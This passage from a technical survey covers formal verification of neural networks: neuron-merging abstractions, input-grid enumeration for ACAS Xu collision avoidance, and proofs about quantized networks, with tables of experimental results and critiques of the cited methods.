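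They compared their tool, NARv, with the earlier method on 900 ACAS Xu robustness questions for each radius, with a limit of one hour per question. Both used Marabou. The table shows the version of the earlier method that merges as much as possible at the start. The sizes are averages over solved questions.

| Radius | Solved, NARv | Solved, earlier method | Hidden neurons, NARv | Hidden neurons, earlier method |
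|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 | 884 | 271 | 828 |
| 0.02 | 881 | 731 | 210 | 824 |
| 0.03 | 893 | 368 | 212 | 784 |
| 0.04 | 886 | 233 | 229 | 684 |

The original networks have 300 hidden neurons, so the earlier method usually finished on a network more than twice the original size. Elboher and colleagues had found much smaller final networks at a radius of 0.1, but they chose inputs where the best advisory was far ahead of the next, which makes robustness easier to prove. NARv reduced the networks by only 10% to 30%. It was more useful on an MNIST network with 512 hidden neurons, where it solved 20 of 25 questions at radius 0.05 within ten hours each, while Marabou alone solved 7.

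Refinement normally makes the verifier start again on the larger network. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) presents a way to reuse some of the earlier work. Suppose the verifier has shown that the small network has no counterexample in which a certain merged, increasing neuron is on. After splitting that neuron in two, it can skip cases in which both parts are on, provided that the other neurons' states match appropriately. The same argument seems to justify skipping cases in which either part is on, because the merged neuron's weighted sum is at least as large as each part's. The first rule alone reduced timeouts from 125 to 102 on 1,080 ACAS Xu questions. The bookkeeping took almost 10% of the running time, and the method requires changes inside the verifier.

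### Tightening the property

Merging often raises the output by a large amount everywhere, and Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022) try to correct for this in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*. If the small network's output is always at least d above the original's, then proving that the small network's output is at most c + d proves that the original's is at most c. They set d to l − u, where l is a lower bound on the small network's output and u is an upper bound on the original's, or to 0 if l − u is negative.

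In the example, the original network's output must not exceed 800. Interval arithmetic shows that this output is at most 714 and that the merged network's output lies between 1,400 and 1,470. The correction of 1,400 − 714 = 686 raises the limit for the merged network to 1,486, and its output stays below that. But the bound of 714 already proves that the original network's output never exceeds 800.

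The correction never proves anything that the bound u on the original network doesn't already prove. The small network's output is at least l, so it can stay at or below c + l − u only if u ≤ c, and in that case u alone proves the property.

Cohen and colleagues report that their tool finished 2,674 questions on ACAS Xu and MNIST networks, compared with 1,618 for the version without the correction. Most of the improvement probably comes from questions that bound propagation could have answered alone. The ACAS Xu results fit this explanation, since the tool finished 397 questions with plain interval bounds, the same number as without any correction, and 851 with tighter symbolic bounds.

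### Keeping the error as an interval

The methods above give only an upper bound on one output, so they need a new small network for each property. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, instead let each weight of the small network be an interval. The resulting interval neural network represents every output that some choice of weights within the intervals can produce.

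Using the smallest interval that contains the original weights would be unsound. If two neurons each output 1 and each have an outgoing weight of 1, they contribute 2 to the next sum, but a merged neuron with a weight of 1 would contribute only 1. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal therefore multiply the outgoing interval by the number of merged neurons. In the running example, the merged neuron has an incoming weight in [−1, 1] and an outgoing weight of 2. Its output is at most 1, so the bound is 2. The inputs need no shift, but the proof does rely on the merged neurons' outputs never being negative. *Abstract Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the result covers only ReLU networks with interval weights, and considers which other activation functions and abstract domains allow sound merging.

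An integer-programming solver never finished computing the exact output range of an ACAS Xu network, but it could handle versions of the network with merged neurons. The upper bounds from the merged versions were loose and varied by as much as a factor of two depending on which neurons were randomly merged.

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, keep the weights as ordinary numbers and put all the error into the biases. They compute an interval for each neuron's output over the given input set, then group neurons whose intervals all lie within a tolerance δ of some value, such as 0. They remove the group and add an interval to each bias in the next layer:

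new bias = old bias + Σ wᵢ[lᵢ, uᵢ],

where the sum runs over the removed neurons. This is sound because each removed neuron's true value lies in its interval [lᵢ, uᵢ]. It works for any activation function applied to each neuron separately and for any number of outputs.

The bound is tight when each removed neuron varies little over the input set. The formula does not depend on how close the neurons are to one another, although Ladner and Althoff describe the method as merging similar neurons. On [−1, 1], both neurons of the running example range over [0, 1], so removing them gives the interval bound [0, 2]. On [0.5, 0.52], the first ranges over [0.5, 0.52] and the second is always 0, so removing both gives the exact range.

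The method finds the intervals with a single step of interval arithmetic before it computes each layer's zonotope, so it never builds the zonotope for the full layer. It begins with a very small network and keeps more neurons if the proof fails. On three MNIST networks with pixel changes of up to 0.01, the reduced networks kept 5% to 15% of the neurons on average and were enough to verify all 100 test images. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) builds proof certificates on networks reduced in this way, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) computes explanations on them.

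### Similarity on sample inputs

The reduced network can be much smaller if it only has to behave like the original on typical data. *DeepAbstract* (2020) runs the original network on a data set and groups neurons whose outputs are close on every input. It keeps one neuron from each group and adds the others' outgoing weights to that neuron's.

In *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023) replace a neuron with a linear combination of other neurons in its layer. If neuron 1 is approximately α₂ times neuron 2 plus α₃ times neuron 3, they delete neuron 1 and add α₂ times its outgoing weights to neuron 2's and α₃ times its outgoing weights to neuron 3's. This can remove a neuron whose output is always about twice another's, which grouping neurons by similar values would miss. On small MNIST networks, accuracy stayed fairly stable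 until they had removed about 60% of the neurons.

Chau and colleagues call such reductions semantic because they compare the values that neurons compute, whereas syntactic reductions compare incoming weights and biases. Neurons with nearly equal weights behave similarly on every input, so a syntactic reduction can give guarantees that do not depend on a sample. But it misses neurons that behave alike on real data despite having different weights, and it was less accurate in the experiments.

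As with distillation, agreement between the two networks on samples doesn't prove that they agree on other inputs. If every sample for the running example is positive, the second neuron outputs 0 on all of them and seems unnecessary. But removing it changes the network's output at x = −1 from 1 to 0. Removing neurons based on samples is sound only with a bound on the resulting error over the whole input set.

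Chau and colleagues derive an error bound for a network with L layers, counting the input layer:

error ≤ b(1 − aᴸ⁻¹)/(1 − a), with a = λ(‖W‖ + η) and b = λ‖W‖ε.

Here ε is the largest difference between a removed neuron and its replacement, ‖W‖ measures the size of the weights, η measures the size of the changes to them, and λ bounds the steepness of the activation function (for ReLU, λ = 1). The bound holds only for inputs on which the replacements are accurate to within ε. A sound method would have to prove this accuracy for every allowed input, for instance by bounding the difference with zonotopes, rather than only check it on samples.

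Even with such a proof, the error bound can be too loose to use. With ‖W‖ = 2, η = 1, ε = 0.01 and six layers, a is 3 and b is 0.02, and the bound on the output error is 2.42. Each additional layer roughly triples the bound. Chau and colleagues describe it as "still not very practical". According to Ladner and Althoff, *DeepAbstract* keeps 80% to 90% of the neurons when it has to provide formal error bounds.

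### Why bound propagation has scaled further

The tests of merging by maximum and minimum weights described above used networks with 144 to 600 hidden neurons, whereas bound propagation runs on image classifiers with more than 13 million. An important reason is that the error from merging need not disappear as the input set shrinks. On [0.5, 0.52], interval arithmetic bounds the running example exactly, at 0.52. Merging gives 1.04 even with the best shift for that set, because it treats the second neuron as on. Branch and bound relies on bounds becoming tight as the cases get smaller, so these merged networks are a poor basis for it.

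Interval biases avoid this problem, but they often remove neurons that were already easy to handle. Ladner and Althoff tested a ReLU network with six layers of 200 neurons, allowing pixel changes of up to 0.005. With a tolerance of 0.0001, 56% of the neurons remained and the method verified every image. With a tolerance of 0.1, 55% remained, but the method verified only 76% of the images. Nearly all the removed neurons must therefore have been off, or almost off, for the whole input set. Removing them saves computation, but a neuron that is always off never needs to be split into cases, so the hard part of the problem remains. The tolerance mattered more in a sigmoid network of the same size, where the share of remaining neurons fell from 64% to 42% and the method still verified every image.

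Current research still uses counterexamples to guide refinement, but often to improve a relaxation of the full network instead of a merged network. For example, the branching rule of Li and colleagues measures a neuron's influence by its coefficient in the linear bound. It uses this coefficient instead of the real network's gradient because the gradient is zero for any neuron that is off at the counterexample, even if the relaxation approximates that neuron very loosely.

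Reduction could still speed up the strongest verifiers, but the experiments above mostly measured improvements over slower ones such as Marabou. Ladner and Althoff point out that a network reduced for one input set remains valid on every subset, so branch and bound could reuse it for all the cases of an input split. The interval biases would stay as wide as for the whole set unless the verifier recomputed them. Reuse looks more promising for a controller that runs repeatedly under nearly constant conditions, such as one that keeps a quadrotor at a fixed altitude. Once the quadrotor has settled, a verifier could reduce the controller for a slightly enlarged set of states and use the reduced network at every later time step, as long as the quadrotor provably stays within that set.

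## Rounding the inputs to a finite grid

Abstractions are needed because a specification usually covers infinitely many inputs. If a network has only a few input variables, its developers can instead round each one to a fixed grid before the network runs. The network then receives only finitely many inputs, and running it on all of them shows whether it meets any given specification. Jia and Rinard (2021) proposed this for ACAS Xu in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*.

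### Verification by enumeration

Jia and Rinard place a rounding layer q in front of the network f and deploy the combination, f(q(x)). The layer rounds each input to the nearest value in a fixed list, and these values need not be evenly spaced. This input quantization does not change the network's weights or arithmetic.

To check a specification, the verifier lists every grid point that some allowed input rounds to and runs the network on each. If all the outputs are acceptable, the specification holds for f(q(x)), because every allowed input rounds to one of these points. If an output is unacceptable, any allowed input that rounds to that point is a real counterexample. The method is therefore sound and complete for the rounded system.

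The list can include grid points outside the specified region. Suppose q rounds the input of the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), to a multiple of 0.5, and the specification requires the output to stay below 0.4 for x between 0 and 0.3. The only grid point in that region is 0, but 0.3 rounds to 0.5, where the output is 0.5. So f satisfies the specification but f(q(x)) does not, and a verifier that checked only the point 0 would wrongly conclude that f(q(x)) does.

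Enumeration can use the same program that will be deployed, as long as that program is deterministic. The result then accounts for the program's arithmetic errors, which many verifiers do not model accurately. Enumeration also works for any architecture because it needs no abstract transformers. In Jia and Rinard's tests, the rounding layer added about 2% to the network's running time.

### Grid checks for a network that does not round

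With a step of 0.5, the grid for the running example on [−1, 1] is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The outputs at these points are 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so the maximum of the rounded system is exactly 1. If the deployed network does not round its inputs, these five runs prove nothing about the inputs in between, where the output could exceed 1.

A grid check becomes sound for the unrounded network if we also know how fast the output can change. A Lipschitz constant L is a number such that the outputs at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. In the running example, L = 1. Every input in [−1, 1] lies within 0.25 of a grid point, so the output is at most 1 + 1 × 0.25 = 1.25.

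Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, states the general rule that a quantity is never positive if it is at most −Lτ at every grid point, where τ is the largest distance from any input to its nearest grid point. This check is sound but not complete. With a step of 0.5, it cannot prove that the output of the running example stays at or below 1.2, although a step of 0.4 is enough. No finite grid can prove that the output never exceeds 1, because its true maximum is exactly 1, which leaves no margin.

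Preciado also calculates that 1 + B√n·L/s points per input are enough for n inputs that each range over [−B, B] and a quantity that always stays at least s below its limit. This gives six points for the running example with the limit of 1.2. With five inputs and the same L and s, it gives 13 per input, or about 370,000 in total. Raising L from 1 to 10 increases this to 113 per input, or about 18 billion in total.

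Small Lipschitz constants are therefore useful, but Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) point out in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* that computing the smallest one for a neural network is intractable. The usual upper bound is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change. In the running example, a change in x moves both hidden neurons by the same amount, so the first layer's factor is 2 when their changes are added. The second layer's factor is 1, so the product is 2, which loosens the output bound from 1.25 to 1.5.

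Badings and colleagues tighten this bound by writing ReLU(x) as ½x + ½|x|. For the linear half, they multiply the layers' weights before measuring the stretch, so positive and negative weights can cancel. In the running example they cancel completely, and the bound becomes ½(0 + 2) = 1, the exact constant.

Badings and colleagues verify that a neural controller reaches a goal, with at least a given probability, before it enters an unsafe state. The proof uses a second network as a certificate. Its value must start at no more than 1, decrease on average at every step, and be very high at unsafe states. For a probability of 99.99%, it must be at least 10,000 there, which raises the certificate's Lipschitz constant. They use the certificate's logarithm instead, which only has to rise to about 9.2. In one of their examples, this allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. They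 also refine the grid only around points where the check fails, and only if a finer grid could help.

Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) had earlier applied the argument to image classifiers in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. They approximated the distance to the nearest misclassified image by searching a grid, with an error that depends on the grid's spacing. An image has so many pixels that they could not search the whole grid, so they computed upper and lower bounds on the distance and gradually tightened them.

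### The ACAS Xu experiment

Jia and Rinard could not obtain the data behind the original ACAS Xu networks, so they modified an open-source system, HorizontalCAS, to generate a similar lookup table. The table has 860,672 grid points, covering 32 distances, 41 angles to the intruder, 41 headings and 4 speeds for each aircraft. They trained two networks on the table and used the property that usually takes verifiers longest to compare enumeration with ReluVal, a verifier based on symbolic intervals.

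| | 5 layers of 50 neurons | 7 layers of 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Same advisory as the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| ReluVal, one property | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Enumeration, all grid points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

ReluVal took 275 times as long on the larger network as on the smaller one, but enumeration took only about twice as long, because it consists of ordinary forward passes. One pass over the grid can also check every property. However, ReluVal analyses the unrounded network, which is a harder problem, so the speedup comes mostly from changing the system being verified.

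Jia and Rinard also report that checking only the 60 grid points inside the property's region takes 0.002 seconds. By their own definition, 60 seems too few. The region covers angles from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and angles just above −0.4 round to −0.471, which is outside it. Including that value raises the count to 90. The pass over the full grid covers all 90 points anyway.

At 98.54% accuracy, the larger network's advisory differs from the table's at about 12,600 grid points, and the average doesn't show where these errors are. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the original ACAS Xu networks with their tables. The networks agreed with 92% to 99% of the table entries where the advisory is "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of those where it is a turn.

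### Correcting the errors, or doing without the network

Once enumeration has found every grid point where the network is wrong, developers can store the right answers separately. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do this for 40 networks that advise on turns and nine that advise on climbing and descending. At run time, the system rounds the input to the nearest grid point and uses the stored correction if there is one, and the network otherwise. The turn networks were right at 99.65% of grid points on average, and their whole system takes up 4.76 MiB. The climb and descent networks were right at 97.77% and have about 4 million grid points each, so corrections fill 221 of their system's 223 MiB.

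The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point, and rounding determines its output for all other inputs. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier version that used DeepPoly and other verifiers to prove agreement over whole boxes of inputs. That takes more work, but the guarantee doesn't depend on rounding.

A network that agrees with the table also reproduces the table's errors. Boniol and colleagues found that four of the ten standard ACAS Xu properties fail on at least one of the five original tables. They also show that a rounded system may not need a network. They turned each 944 MB table into a binary decision diagram, a graph that applies yes/no tests to the input bits and stores repeated parts only once. The diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 MB each and reproduce every advisory exactly. However, they omit the scores behind the advisories, which ACAS Xu needs when there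 is more than one intruder.

### Tracing collisions backwards

Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on how they move and on later advisories, so a property of a single network run cannot settle it. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyzes the closed loop of networks and aircraft for the original 45 networks. It makes favourable assumptions: the sensors are perfect, the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, and the other aircraft also keeps its speed constant and follows every advisory immediately.

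Bak and Tran round the relative position of the two aircraft, their speeds and the heading, then convert these rounded values into the distance and angles that the networks expect. Only the networks receive rounded values, while the aircraft move continuously. In their first attempt, the grid cells were 500 feet wide in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading.

The search begins with the unsafe states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. Bak and Tran cover them with 1,267,200 small sets, each with a definite last advisory. For each set, the algorithm does the following:

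1. It computes exactly which states one second earlier lead into the set under that advisory. This is possible because the aircraft's motion during one advisory follows linear equations, which can be run backwards.
2. It finds the grid cells that overlap these earlier states and runs the networks on each cell's rounded state. It keeps only the cells where a network really gives that advisory.
3. It repeats both steps from the parts it has kept.

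If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart and the system is not yet active, it has found a path from a permitted start to a collision. If it runs out of earlier states first, no permitted start leads to that set. When this happens for every set, the rounded system is safe.

The search usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute, and replaying such paths without rounding showed that the original system collides too. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path.

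Bak and Tran then limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used smaller cells. The algorithm checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe in this range. For speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and further refinement revealed a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second.

Random simulation would probably have missed that collision, which occurs while the vertical separation is shrinking. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations of this kind. They split them into batches of 1.5 million, the number of encounters used to test the original networks. Batches averaged 0.07 collisions, and in none of the collisions was the own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second.

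Bak and Tran prove that repeated refinement ends either with a safe rounded system or with a real collision in the original system. But the rounded system can be safe when the original is not, so a proof of safety helps only if the aircraft uses the rounding. The analysis also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

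### How the number of points grows

Enumeration is practical only for a handful of inputs. With 41 values for each, five inputs give 41⁵ points, or about 1.2 × 10⁸. Jia and Rinard's larger network processes about a million points per second on one processor core, and at that speed five inputs take two minutes, six take 80 minutes, and ten take more than 400 years. A 784-pixel image with 41 values per pixel gives more than 10¹²⁰⁰ points, too many for any hardware to enumerate.

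Digital images are already rounded, since each pixel of a grey image usually has one of 256 values. Having a finite number of inputs is not enough to make checking them all practical, and the same is true of text prompts. But a specification can cover a much smaller family of images. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents VeriVis, a tool that checks every image obtainable from a given one by, for example, rotating it within a certain range. There are infinitely many angles, but software that rotates an image moves each pixel to a whole-number position, so nearly equal angles give the same result. VeriVis computes the angles at which some pixel changes position and tests one angle for each distinct image. For a 299 × 299 image and rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, this takes at most 95,496 tests.

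VeriVis only needs to run the network, so Pei and colleagues could apply it to commercial vision services as well as large image classifiers and self-driving models. Across 15 systems and 12 kinds of change, it proved the property for 31.7% of the tested images on average. Each proof covers one kind of change to one image, as the software performs it. It does not cover the slightly different pixel values that a camera physically tilted by 2 degrees would record.

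## Proofs about quantized networks

Many deployed networks round their weights and arithmetic as well as their inputs. This quantization stores weights and neuron values as small integers, often 8-bit, which saves memory and energy. Tesla's self-driving chip, for example, mainly runs 8-bit networks (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022, *QVIP*). The quantized network computes a slightly different function from the original, so a proof about one does not automatically cover the other. A developer can either bound the difference and allow for it, or verify the quantized network directly.

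### Scale, rounding and clipping

Fixed-point quantization with F fractional bits multiplies a number by 2^F, rounds the result to the nearest integer, and clips that integer to the range the bits can hold. A signed 4-bit format with two fractional bits holds the integers from −8 to 7. The number 1.2345 becomes 4 × 1.2345 = 4.938, which rounds to 5, representing 5/4 = 1.25. The number 3 becomes 12, which clips to 7, representing 7/4 = 1.75.

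The software libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow use a more general rule, which Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, write as

q = round(x/s + z), where q stands for the value s(q − z).

The scale s is the size of one step, and the zero point z is the integer that stands for 0. Fixed-point quantization is the special case with s = 2⁻ᶠ and z = 0.

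A quantized neuron adds up its inputs in integers, rescales and rounds the sum, and clips the result to a fixed range. The lower limit of 0 acts as the ReLU, but the upper limit has no counterpart in the original network. Clipping there can change a value by any amount, while rounding changes it by at most half a step.

### Why proofs do not carry over

Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give the example of a small network that computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂) and must output at least 2.7. At the input (0.749, 0.498), the exact output of 2.745 meets this requirement, but with six fractional bits they get about 2.69, which is too low.

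Their figure depends on rounding the inputs down, to 47/64 and 31/64. Rounding to the nearest step gives 0.75 and 0.5, and the output is then 2.75, which is acceptable again. So whether a specification holds can depend even on the rounding mode. Conversely, if the output had to be at least 2.747, the original network would violate the specification and the version that rounds to the nearest step would satisfy it.

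Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) showed that a property proved at 6 bits may not hold at 8. According to Zhang and colleagues, they found that neither robustness nor its absence is monotonic in the number of bits for networks quantized after training. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, add that Giacobbe and colleagues found specifications that hold at some precisions but not others, both in a constructed network and in networks from practice.

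This can happen even in a network with a single weight. Suppose the network computes 0.3x, and its output at x = 1 must be at least 0.3. Rounding the weight to one, two, three, four, five and six fractional bits gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.3125, 0.3125 and 0.2969. The specification holds with one, four and five bits, and fails with two, three and six. Each extra bit halves the largest possible rounding error, but the rounded weight can still be above or below 0.3.

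Quantization-aware training, which accounts for rounding while the network learns, can produce a steadier trend in robustness as the number of bits increases. In the QVIP tests, networks trained this way became much more robust with more bits, although their accuracy barely changed. But this is a trend over many images, so a proof for one image at 6 bits still proves nothing about that image at 8 bits.

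Huang and colleagues report that quantized networks resisted small input changes less well than their originals but resisted large changes better. The result for large changes is doubtful because they count undecided images as resistant, and their verifier left more images undecided for the quantized networks than for the originals.

### Carrying a margin from one network to the other

A proof does carry over if we know how far apart the two networks can be. Suppose that each output of the quantized network differs from the corresponding output of the original by at most δ, for every input in the region. Let s be the original's score for the correct class and t its score for some other class. In the quantized network the first score is at least s − δ and the second is at most t + δ, so their difference is at least

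(s − δ) − (t + δ) = (s − t) − 2δ.

A margin of m proved for the original network therefore guarantees a margin of m − 2δ for the quantized network. If m is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, a margin of 0.3 remains. If m is at most 2δ, the quantized network may or may not be robust. Likewise, a margin of m proved for the quantized network guarantees a margin of m − 2δ for the original. For a specification that limits only a single output, the margin shrinks by δ instead of 2δ.

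The 2δ term assumes the worst case, in which the correct class's score falls by δ and another class's score rises by δ. If quantization raised every score by 0.1, δ would be 0.1, but the margin would not change. A verifier can account for this by adding the usual layer that computes score differences to both networks, then bounding how much quantization can change those differences. This bound replaces 2δ and is never larger than 2δ if the bounds are exact.

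### Bounding the difference

Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting the ranges usually gives too large a value for δ. Suppose a quantized version of the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, rounds its input and its neurons' values to multiples of 0.25. On [−1, 1] both versions have outputs between 0 and 1, so subtracting the ranges gives δ = 1, which is the difference when one network receives x = 1 and the other receives x = 0. But both networks receive the same x, and rounding moves it by at most 0.125. Since |x| changes no faster than x, the true δ is 0.125.

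Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, instead follow the difference itself from layer to layer. If a weight w and an input x become w̃ and x̃ in the quantized network, then

w̃x̃ − wx = w̃(x̃ − x) + (w̃ − w)x.

The first term carries forward the difference from the previous layer, and the second adds the effect of rounding the weight. For example, if rounding changes the weight from 1.2 to 1.25 and x lies between 0.4 and 0.8, the second term lies between 0.02 and 0.04. QEBVerif adds these terms over all inputs of the neuron, includes the change in the bias, and allows half a step either way for rounding the sum. A further rule, with a case for each combination of ranges, gives the difference after the ReLU in one network and the clipping in the other.

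In the running example, the input difference is at most 0.125, the weights of 1 and −1 are exact, and the sums are already multiples of 0.25. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so each neuron's difference stays within 0.125, and adding the two gives δ = 0.25. This bound is twice the true value but a quarter of the bound from subtraction.

QEBVerif can compute these differences with plain intervals or with linear bounds in the style of DeepPoly. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on 8-bit MNIST networks, using 30 images, pixel changes of up to 3 steps, and five proposed error bounds from 1 to 8. The table shows how many of the 150 error bounds each method proved. Some of the proposed bounds may be false, so proving all 150 may be impossible.

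| Hidden layers | Subtracting ranges | Differences, intervals | Differences, linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 64 | 135 | 136 |
| 2 of 100 | 0 | 66 | 108 |
| 3 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| 2 of 512 | 1 | 50 | 128 |
| 4 of 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

Linear bounds can prove less than subtracting ranges. On a 4-bit ACAS Xu network with the smallest input region, linear bounds proved none of 25 error bounds, while subtracting ranges proved 15. With so few bits, half a quantization step is a large error, and the linear bounds add it at every neuron and let it grow through the layers. At 10 bits, the linear bounds proved 25 and subtraction proved none.

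When the bounds are too loose, QEBVerif describes both networks exactly as one mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and passes it to a solver. This makes the method complete. Of 2,700 questions about ACAS Xu and the four smaller MNIST architectures, the linear bounds alone proved 60%, and adding the solver raised the share settled within an hour to 89%.

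These measurements cannot be used directly in the transfer rule. They bound the error only for the predicted class's score, but the rule requires a bound for every score, because another class's score could rise too. QEBVerif also compares the networks only on inputs that are already integers, such as 8-bit pixels. This is enough to carry a proof from the original network to the quantized one, which receives only integer inputs. A proof about the quantized network would still not rule out the original failing at an input between the integer points.

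### Error bounds from zonotopes

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* instead encloses each network's outputs in a zonotope and subtracts one zonotope from the other. Its main contribution is a single rule that handles rounding and clipping together and adds one noise symbol per neuron instead of two. If a neuron's sum x, measured in quantization steps, stays inside the clipping range, the rule represents the output as x + ½ε, where ε is the new symbol. If x ranges over [1.2, 3.4], this gives [0.7, 3.9], although the true outputs are only 1, 2 and 3. A second version of the method therefore adds constraints that keep the output between 1 and 3, and uses them in linear programs solved at the end. If both ends of x's range round to the same integer, the output is constant and the rule adds no error.

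The tests used 10 ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits, always around the same input point. The table gives the average width of the error interval for each radius, in steps of 1/256.

| Radius | Zonotopes | Zonotopes with constraints | QEBVerif, linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

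Plain zonotopes took 0.002 seconds on average, zonotopes with constraints took 0.38, and QEBVerif took 0.56. For small regions, the constrained version was faster and tighter than QEBVerif, mostly because of the 6-bit networks. At radius 6 and 6 bits, its average width was 5.1, compared with 34.3 for QEBVerif. At 10 bits, QEBVerif was slightly tighter, with an average width of 2.8 compared with 3.7 for the constrained version.

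For larger regions, the zonotope bounds barely reflect the effect of quantization. At radius 19 they changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although the rounding steps are 16 times as large at 6 bits. The method relaxes each network's ReLUs separately, so the relaxation errors of the two networks add up and cannot cancel. Giving both networks the same noise symbols for their inputs hardly changed the average width, which suggests that the relaxations cause most of the excess width.

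Even the best entry in the table is of limited use for transferring proofs. An error interval of width 1.4 means that δ is at least 0.7, so the original network would need a proven margin above 1.4. For comparison, QEBVerif tried to prove error bounds of up to 0.4 for ACAS Xu.

### Probabilistic certificates of similarity

Probabilistic certificates of similarity, such as SimCert (2026), give weaker assurance than a sound error bound, which holds for every input in the region. They limit only how often two networks differ by a large amount. For example, if the outputs differ by less than 0.1 on all of 3,000 inputs drawn at random from the region, then with 95% confidence they differ by 0.1 or more on at most 0.1% of the region.

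The transfer rule cannot use this 0.1 as its δ, because the margin may vanish somewhere in the remaining 0.1%. This risk may be acceptable if future inputs are random draws from the same distribution, but not against an attacker, who can search for inputs where the margin vanishes.

### Verifying the quantized network directly

Verifying the quantized network directly needs no δ, and exact solvers can decide any question about it given enough time. Rounding makes this difficult because a neuron whose output is rounded and clipped to k bits is a step function with up to 2ᵏ levels, while a ReLU has only one bend. A few linear inequalities describe such a step function poorly.

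Bit-vector solvers avoid the problem by reasoning about fixed-length strings of bits, so they can represent each multiplication and rounding exactly as the hardware performs it. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner used one to verify networks with several bits per number. Henzinger and colleagues made this approach much faster by first running interval arithmetic to find which clipping cases can never occur and how many bits each sum needs. Their encoding also reuses the results of multiplications, such as by computing 6x as 3x shifted by one binary digit.

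They tested it on a 6-bit MNIST network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons (52,650 parameters). The solver settled all 99 questions when each pixel could change by 1, and 54 of 97 when each could change by 4. The earlier encoding, with the same underlying solver, settled 92 and 1 respectively. The median time fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. Almost all of the gain came from a coarse abstraction, the use of intervals to simplify the clipping, even though the final answer is exact. Removing the interval analysis cut the number of questions solved across all radii from 318 to 107, while removing the reuse of multiplications cut it only to 316.

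Integer programming describes the rounding with two inequalities. If a is the exact sum and y is an integer variable, then

a − ½ < y ≤ a + ½

leaves only one possible value for y, the rounded sum. Clipping needs extra variables that are 0 or 1, much like the on/off choices for ReLUs. QVIP, the first tool to verify quantized networks by integer programming, was about 100 times as fast as the bit-vector method of Henzinger and colleagues. Its test networks had 858 to 894 neurons, but 784 of those were the input pixels.

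EQV, the tool from Huang and colleagues, handles quantization as PyTorch performs it, including scales and zero points. It first tries interval analysis and a search for counterexamples, and calls the integer-programming solver only if both fail. The search follows gradients, which rounding would reduce to zero, so EQV treats rounding as having a slope of 1. The largest network had two hidden layers of 512 neurons. With pixel changes of up to 4 steps and a limit of 30 minutes per image, EQV proved 88 of 100 images robust, found violations for 1, and left 11 undecided. With changes of up to 8 steps, it proved only 16 robust and left 82 undecided.

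Sena and colleagues treat the network as source code and apply software verification tools to it. They replace smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid with lookup tables, so their method is not restricted to ReLUs. It verified networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour.

### Does quantization make verification harder?

The quantized networks in these tests are tiny compared with VGG-16, for which α,β-CROWN has proved specifications in full precision. Henzinger and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation by proving that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification is a bit-vector formula, which can apply "and", "or" and "not" to all the bits of a number at once. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. Since verification over the real numbers is NP-complete,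 they concluded that quantization makes the problem harder.

The proof encodes statements that mix "for every" and "there exists", such as "for every bit a there is a bit b that differs from it". The network represents a by the constant string 01, which lists its two possible values, and b by a two-bit input that gives the choice of b for each value of a. The specification requires the two strings to differ at every position. The input 10 satisfies this, so the statement is true. With k "for every" variables there are 2ᵏ cases, so each number in the network needs 2ᵏ bits.

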